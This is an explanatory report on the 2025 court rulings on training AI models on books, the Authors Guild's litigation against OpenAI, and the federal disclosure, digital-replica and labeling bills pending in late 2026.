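In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled two days apart on whether AI companies could train on books. Both found the training highly transformative and ruled that it was fair use on the evidence before them, but they disagreed sharply about dilution.

The first case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, concerned a library of books Anthropic had built. According to Willkie's *Fair Use or Foul Play* (2026), the company bought and scanned some of the books and knowingly took others from pirate sites. Judge William Alsup said the authors' complaint about competing works was like complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competition. He said copyright law does not protect authors from such competition.

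Alsup also noted that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to keep infringing text from reaching them, and that the authors had not alleged any infringing output. This is close to the Office's approach to guardrails. It also shows what worries the Guild, because Anthropic controlled the software.

*Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case* (Publishers Weekly) reported the Guild's objection that Alsup had ignored harm from "market saturation." The Guild also disputed his analogy to human readers, saying that people do not make permanent digital copies of every book they read. Rasenberger was more positive about the ruling as a whole, telling NPR in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2025) that its impact on authors was "actually quite good" because the judge had understood the piracy and the law provides damages for it. The later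 settlement showed that she was right about the money.

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (U.S. District Court, N.D. California, 2025), Judge Vince Chhabria took nearly the opposite view of dilution. He thought Alsup's comparison missed the difference in scale, because one person with an AI system can produce countless competing works with very little time or effort. He expected the dilution argument to win in many cases. He thought the harm would vary, and might be far greater for unknown writers than for famous ones.

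Meta won anyway for lack of evidence, because the 13 authors suing it had concentrated on other arguments. Peters reported in *Meta's AI copyright win comes with a warning about fair use* that Chhabria remained unconvinced that such training was fair use. His discussion of dilution is therefore a strong hint to future plaintiffs, but no author has yet won a case because of it.

Chhabria was more persuasive on scale, because a rule that works for human students may work badly for a machine that can write a novel in minutes. But scale alone does not explain why copyright should protect authors from books that copy none of their expression, so Alsup's objection is still a serious one. Resolving the question will take a case with good evidence, such as sales data from genres where AI-generated books have become common.

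The two judges agreed, however, that losing fees for licensing books as training data does not count as market harm to authors. Chhabria considered the argument for counting it circular, for much the same reason that Katherine Lee and her colleagues had given the Office. The Office, by contrast, had accepted lost licensing income as a harm wherever a market exists or is likely to develop. If other courts follow the two judges, the Guild's growing list of licensing deals will help it much less in court than it expects.

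Neither ruling binds the New York court hearing the Guild's case against OpenAI. That court must follow the federal appeals court that decided the Google Books case. *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, cites a more recent opinion emphasizing direct substitution, in which a new use gives the public the original's protected expression. This emphasis favors OpenAI on market dilution, but it would help the authors if they can show that ChatGPT reproduces their books.

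On September 4, 2026, the Authors Guild (2026) and its co-plaintiffs asked Judge Sidney Stein to reject the fair use defense. In their motion, they call the ChatGPT models an "existential threat" to people who write and publish books, according to MLex's *OpenAI built models on 'mass piracy' posing 'existential threat'* (2026). OpenAI and Microsoft filed their own motions. The schedule gave the parties until November 6 to file their final replies, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026).

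## The federal bills the Guild supports and how they would work

The Guild has backed several bills that would require AI companies to disclose which books they copied, which a court win over OpenAI would not force the rest of the industry to do. It also supports bills on AI imitations of real people, labels for AI-generated text, and training without permission. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. This Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will then have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed.

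| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act | Require public notice of works used in training | Expired with the previous Congress in January 2025 |
| CLEAR Act | Require public notice of registered works used in training | In committee in the Senate |
| TRAIN Act | Let owners subpoena training records about their own works | In committee in both chambers |
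| NO FAKES Act | Give people control over AI replicas of their voice and likeness | Senate committee approved it in June; one senator blocked it on the floor in September |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Let authors sue over training without consent | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
| Senator Blackburn's framework | Establish that unauthorized training is not fair use | Discussion draft |
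| Labeling bills | Require labels on AI-generated content | Introduced |

### Public notice of the works used

Adam Schiff introduced the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act in April 2024, while still in the House. As Chauvet explained in *The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act* (2024), anyone who created or materially altered a training dataset would have had to send the Copyright Office a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted works used. The notice would have been due at least 30 days before consumers could use the AI system or, for systems already on the market, within 30 days after the law took effect. The Office would have put the notices in a public database and set penalties of at least $5,000 for failing to file.

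In a statement the Authors Guild published, Rasenberger said the bill created "a robust framework for transparency" that would let authors find out when a model had trained on their work "and demand a license." But the bill would not have banned unlicensed training or made anyone pay for it, as Chauvet noted, so a company could have refused an author's demand for a license.

In February 2026 Schiff, by then a senator, introduced a revised version with John Curtis, a Utah Republican. The U.S. Senate's *CLEAR Act* (2026), short for Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act, would require developers to report only works with a registered copyright. They would have to file a notice at least 30 days before releasing a model to anyone, even for free, or using it commercially, even inside their own company. Notices for existing models would be due 30 days after the Copyright Office issued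 its rules, so the deadline could fall almost 13 months after the bill became law.

The bill lets the Office decide how much a company must report about each work. For a novel, the title, author and registration number would probably be enough. The bill does not require a company to report where it got its copies, although piracy cost Anthropic $1.5 billion.

If a developer failed to file, the owner of a work it had used could sue. The court could impose a penalty of at least $5,000 for each failure, up to $2.5 million a year, and the money would go to the Copyright Office, not the author. Anthropic's settlement was 600 times that annual maximum. The court could also make the company pay the owner's legal fees and order it to stop using the work until it filed the notice. For a large company, that order would be a more serious threat than the penalty, because it is hard to remove one novel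 from a trained model.

### Subpoenas under the TRAIN Act

Senator Peter Welch's Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act, or TRAIN Act, would leave it to each copyright owner to ask AI developers whether their work was used in training. Welch introduced the bill in November 2024 and reintroduced it in July 2025 with Adam Schiff, Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. A Democrat and a Republican introduced it in the House in January 2026.

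The U.S. Senate's *TRAIN Act* (2024) applied to companies that merely deploy a model as well as those that develop one. The U.S. Senate's *TRAIN Act* (2025) applies only to developers, including companies that retrain someone else's model. It would work like this:

1. The owner, or someone she authorizes, drafts a subpoena and swears to a good-faith belief that the developer trained on her work. She also swears that she will use what she receives only to protect her rights.
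2. A clerk at any federal district court checks the paperwork and issues the subpoena. No judge has to decide whether her suspicion is reasonable.
3. The developer must promptly give her copies of her works from its training material, or records that identify them with certainty. She cannot ask about other people's works, and she cannot pass on what she receives without permission.
4. If the developer does not comply, a court will presume that it copied her work unless it proves otherwise.

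A court can sanction an owner who makes a request in bad faith. Bad faith would be hard to prove, because the bill requires only a "subjective" belief, meaning that the owner must be sincere but does not need good evidence.

*Welch Leads Bipartisan Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators* (2025), from Senator Peter Welch's office, compares the process to one that copyright owners already use against internet piracy. It also quotes David Israelite, the head of a music publishers' association, who said the bill would institute "precise record-keeping standards," but the bill's text contains no such standards. The presumption of copying gives companies a reason to keep records, but a company that deleted its training files might argue that it complied by handing over everything it still had.

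### What one novelist would learn

Suppose a novelist has written three books. Her publisher registered the first two, and she published the third herself without registering it. A company has trained a model on all three and plans to release the model on June 1.

Under the CLEAR Act, the company would have to file its notice by May 2. She could find her first two novels in the public database and write to the company about a license before the model came out. Her third novel would not be listed. If the company had left all her books out of the notice, she could sue, but she would have to find another way to show that it had used them.

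A TRAIN Act subpoena could get her that evidence. If the chatbot can describe a minor character in her third novel, which hardly anyone has reviewed, she could swear that she suspects the company trained on her books. The company would then have to send her records of all three, because the Act does not require registration. The drawback, as Ropers Majeski's *Prompting Protection* points out, is that she has to suspect the company first. She would also need a separate subpoena for every developer, and other authors would learn nothing from the answers. A group like the Guild could reduce the work by filing requests for members who authorized it.

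By either route, she now knows that the company copied her novels, but nobody has paid her. To get damages, she would have to register the third book and then sue for infringement. The company would argue that its training was fair use, and neither bill changes the four factors a judge would weigh in deciding that. Proving that a company copied books is often the easier part of these cases, since OpenAI has conceded that it must reproduce works to learn from them. The bills would help most against companies that have kept their training data secret and that nobody has yet sued.

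The information could still affect how strong her case is. Copies of the files, unlike records that only list her titles, might show that the files came from a pirate site, which could matter a great deal after the Anthropic ruling.

### The libraries' objection and Perlmutter's testimony

Libraries are worried about the public notice bills. The Association of Research Libraries said in *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing* (2026) that it had not explicitly opposed the TRAIN Act but considered other disclosure bills "unworkable and undesirable for libraries."

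This objection is easy to understand because the CLEAR Act has no exemption for libraries, universities or noncommercial research. A university library that wanted to give away a small model trained on its digitized collection would first have to work out which books had registered copyrights, summarize each one and wait 30 days.

Chauvet described practical problems with the 2024 bill that would affect large companies too. Developers would have to identify millions of works, and inconsistent descriptions would make the database hard to search. The Copyright Office would have to build and maintain the database while still modernizing its computer systems.

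These problems are much smaller for published books than for photographs or web pages, because books usually have a title, a named author and an ISBN. Congress could start with books and exempt noncommercial research. That would address much of the libraries' concern and still give most of the Guild's members what they want.

Shira Perlmutter discussed the TRAIN Act at a Senate hearing on May 12, 2026. According to ARL, she called it a "critically important goal" for copyright owners to know when AI companies train on their works, and described the bill as a creative alternative to other kinds of disclosure. She thought fair use seemed to be working adequately and that amending it could be premature, and suggested that legal uncertainty was encouraging owners and developers to make licensing deals. This is less reassuring for novelists, because the Guild understood that the big AI companies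 were turning down most offers.

### The NO FAKES Act

Perlmutter was more definite about digital replicas, which are realistic AI-made imitations of a person's voice or appearance. *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (Perlmutter, 2026) lists a federal right against them first among her priorities for legislation. The Copyright Office had recommended such a right in its July 2024 report on digital replicas. Under its proposal, the right would protect everyone, famous or not, from people who knowingly distribute unauthorized replicas. The Office also recommended allowances for free speech, a safe harbor for online services and limits on how far people could sign away the right.

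The NO FAKES Act would create such a right. The version that senators and representatives introduced on May 20, 2026, was the fourth in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Authors Guild says it consulted on the legislation, and Rasenberger called it a significant step in "protecting creators' rights to their own persona."

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, as approved by the Judiciary Committee, would give every person the right to authorize digital replicas of themselves. People could license this right during their lifetime but not sell it outright. A license could last at most ten years and would have to include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, though union agreements could set other terms.

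After an author's death, the right would belong to her heirs for ten years. They could renew it five years at a time, up to 70 years after her death, if they kept using her voice or likeness publicly. If she had narrated her own audiobooks, keeping the recordings on sale would count as public use. Record companies could sue over replicas of artists under exclusive contract to them, but book publishers could sue only if an author had licensed the right to them.

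An author could sue someone who knowingly sold an audiobook in a clone of her voice, or who advertised a book with a fake video of her praising it. She could also notify the website carrying the material, which would then have to remove it as soon as feasible. A site built around users' uploads would also have to remove identical copies posted later, identifying them by a digital fingerprint, a code unique to each piece of material.

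A website that broke the law despite a good-faith effort to comply would owe $25,000 per work, or the victim's losses plus the site's profits if that total were higher. Without that effort, the fixed damages could reach $750,000 per work. Makers of general-purpose AI tools would not be liable for replicas that other people made with those tools.

The bill has exceptions for news, documentaries, biography, commentary, scholarship, satire and parody. These matter to the Guild because its members include journalists and biographers. A documentary could use a replica as long as it did not give the false impression that the person had taken part. The exceptions do not cover sexually explicit replicas. A written portrayal of a real person is not a digital replica, so novelists could still put politicians in their books.

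Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18, but that three Republicans and one Democrat raised concerns that it did not protect speech well enough. NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the bill would push websites to remove lawful material and that its process for challenging removals was unworkable. YouTube and TikTok supported the bill.

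NetChoice has a good point about removals. To get a video restored, a satirist would have to sign a statement in front of a notary and agree to the jurisdiction of a federal court. The website could still refuse, and if it agreed, it would have to wait at least 14 days. The person who complained would only have to sign a notice stating a good-faith belief that the video was unauthorized and that no exception applied.

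The bill includes some protection against overreach. Senders would owe at least $25,000 for each knowingly false notice, and a website would owe only actual damages if it reasonably believed that a video was not a digital replica. But the limit on damages would not help a website that knows a video is a replica and reasonably believes it is a parody. That website could avoid almost all legal risk by taking the video down.

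NetChoice also complained that the bill would not create a uniform national standard. This is correct, because the bill would leave in place state laws on digital replicas that existed on January 2, 2025.

On September 30, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had raised concerns in committee, single-handedly blocked the bill on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill can still pass despite his objection, but its sponsors now need time for a full debate and vote, and this Congress has little time left.

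### Imitations of an author's style

In 2023, the Guild asked Congress to make AI companies pay for using writers' recognizable styles. The NO FAKES Act would not do this, because it covers only how people sound and look. Under the bill, David Baldacci could sue someone who sold a thriller narrated in his cloned voice, but not someone who had a chatbot write a thriller in his style and sold it under another name.

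The Authors Guild acknowledged this limit when it endorsed the bill. It said it was still lobbying for protection against imitations of authors' writing and against people who use authors' names to sell low-quality AI-generated books.

The Copyright Office took creators' worries about style seriously in its July 2024 report, but it did not recommend a right over style. It thought existing laws might already help when an imitation was unfair or deceptive. It later said that imitating a style can count as market harm, but this matters only in fair use cases and gives authors no right they can enforce.

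The Office was right to be cautious. Crime writers have borrowed from Raymond Chandler for generations, and he learned from earlier writers. Congress could protect human writers from lawsuits by limiting a new right to AI imitations, but judges would still have to decide which features are Baldacci's own and which are common to thrillers. Misuse of an author's name is easier to address, because a seller who falsely names Baldacci as a book's author is deceiving the buyer.

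### Consent, piracy and labels

Some of the bills the Guild supports would go well beyond disclosure. The Guild says the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would let authors sue developers that used their work without consent. Because the lack of consent would itself be the basis of the lawsuit, authors might avoid much of the argument over fair use.

Senator Blackburn's framework would establish that unauthorized training on copyrighted works is not fair use. Of these proposals, it comes closest to what the Guild has wanted since 2023, but Blackburn may not be able to keep the rule in a final bill. Her spokesperson told Roll Call in June that she was negotiating a broad AI package with the White House. The spokesperson said the package would include the NO FAKES Act, a child safety bill and age verification, but did not mention a rule on training.

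The Guild supports the Block BEARD Act and a similar House bill, which would let courts order internet providers to block foreign pirate sites. Perlmutter also favored this kind of law, with safeguards. Blocking these sites could make it harder for companies to get pirated books, but it would not affect copies they already have.

The labeling bills would address the large number of AI-generated books. One would create a federal system for labeling AI content in general, and another, from Representative Valerie Foushee, is specifically about text. Rasenberger also endorsed the AI Labeling Act. *Bill would require clear labels on AI-made content*, from Senator John Curtis's office, quotes her statement that readers "deserve to know" whether a human or a machine wrote what they are reading.

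Text is especially hard to label because anyone can copy the words without the label. Congress would also have to decide how much AI help requires a label.

### The White House position

The White House wants the courts to decide whether training AI on copyrighted material is fair use, and it opposes any action by Congress that would affect their decision. In its March 2026 legislative framework, the administration said it believes that such training does not violate copyright law, but it acknowledged that others disagree (quoted in Giella, 2026, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*).

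Blackburn's rule on fair use plainly conflicts with that position, and the right to sue over training without consent probably does too. The CLEAR and TRAIN Acts are easier to reconcile with it, because they would reveal what companies copied without changing whether the copying was legal.

The White House agrees with the Guild on some other points. It supports protection against unauthorized digital replicas, and it suggested that Congress consider a licensing system in which owners could negotiate together "without incurring antitrust liability." The Guild had asked the White House for an antitrust exemption five months earlier.

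In September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI in the New York litigation, which includes the Guild's lawsuit. According to Giella, the department told the court that the United States has a strong interest in "rejecting any argument" that training language models on copyrighted texts violates copyright law.
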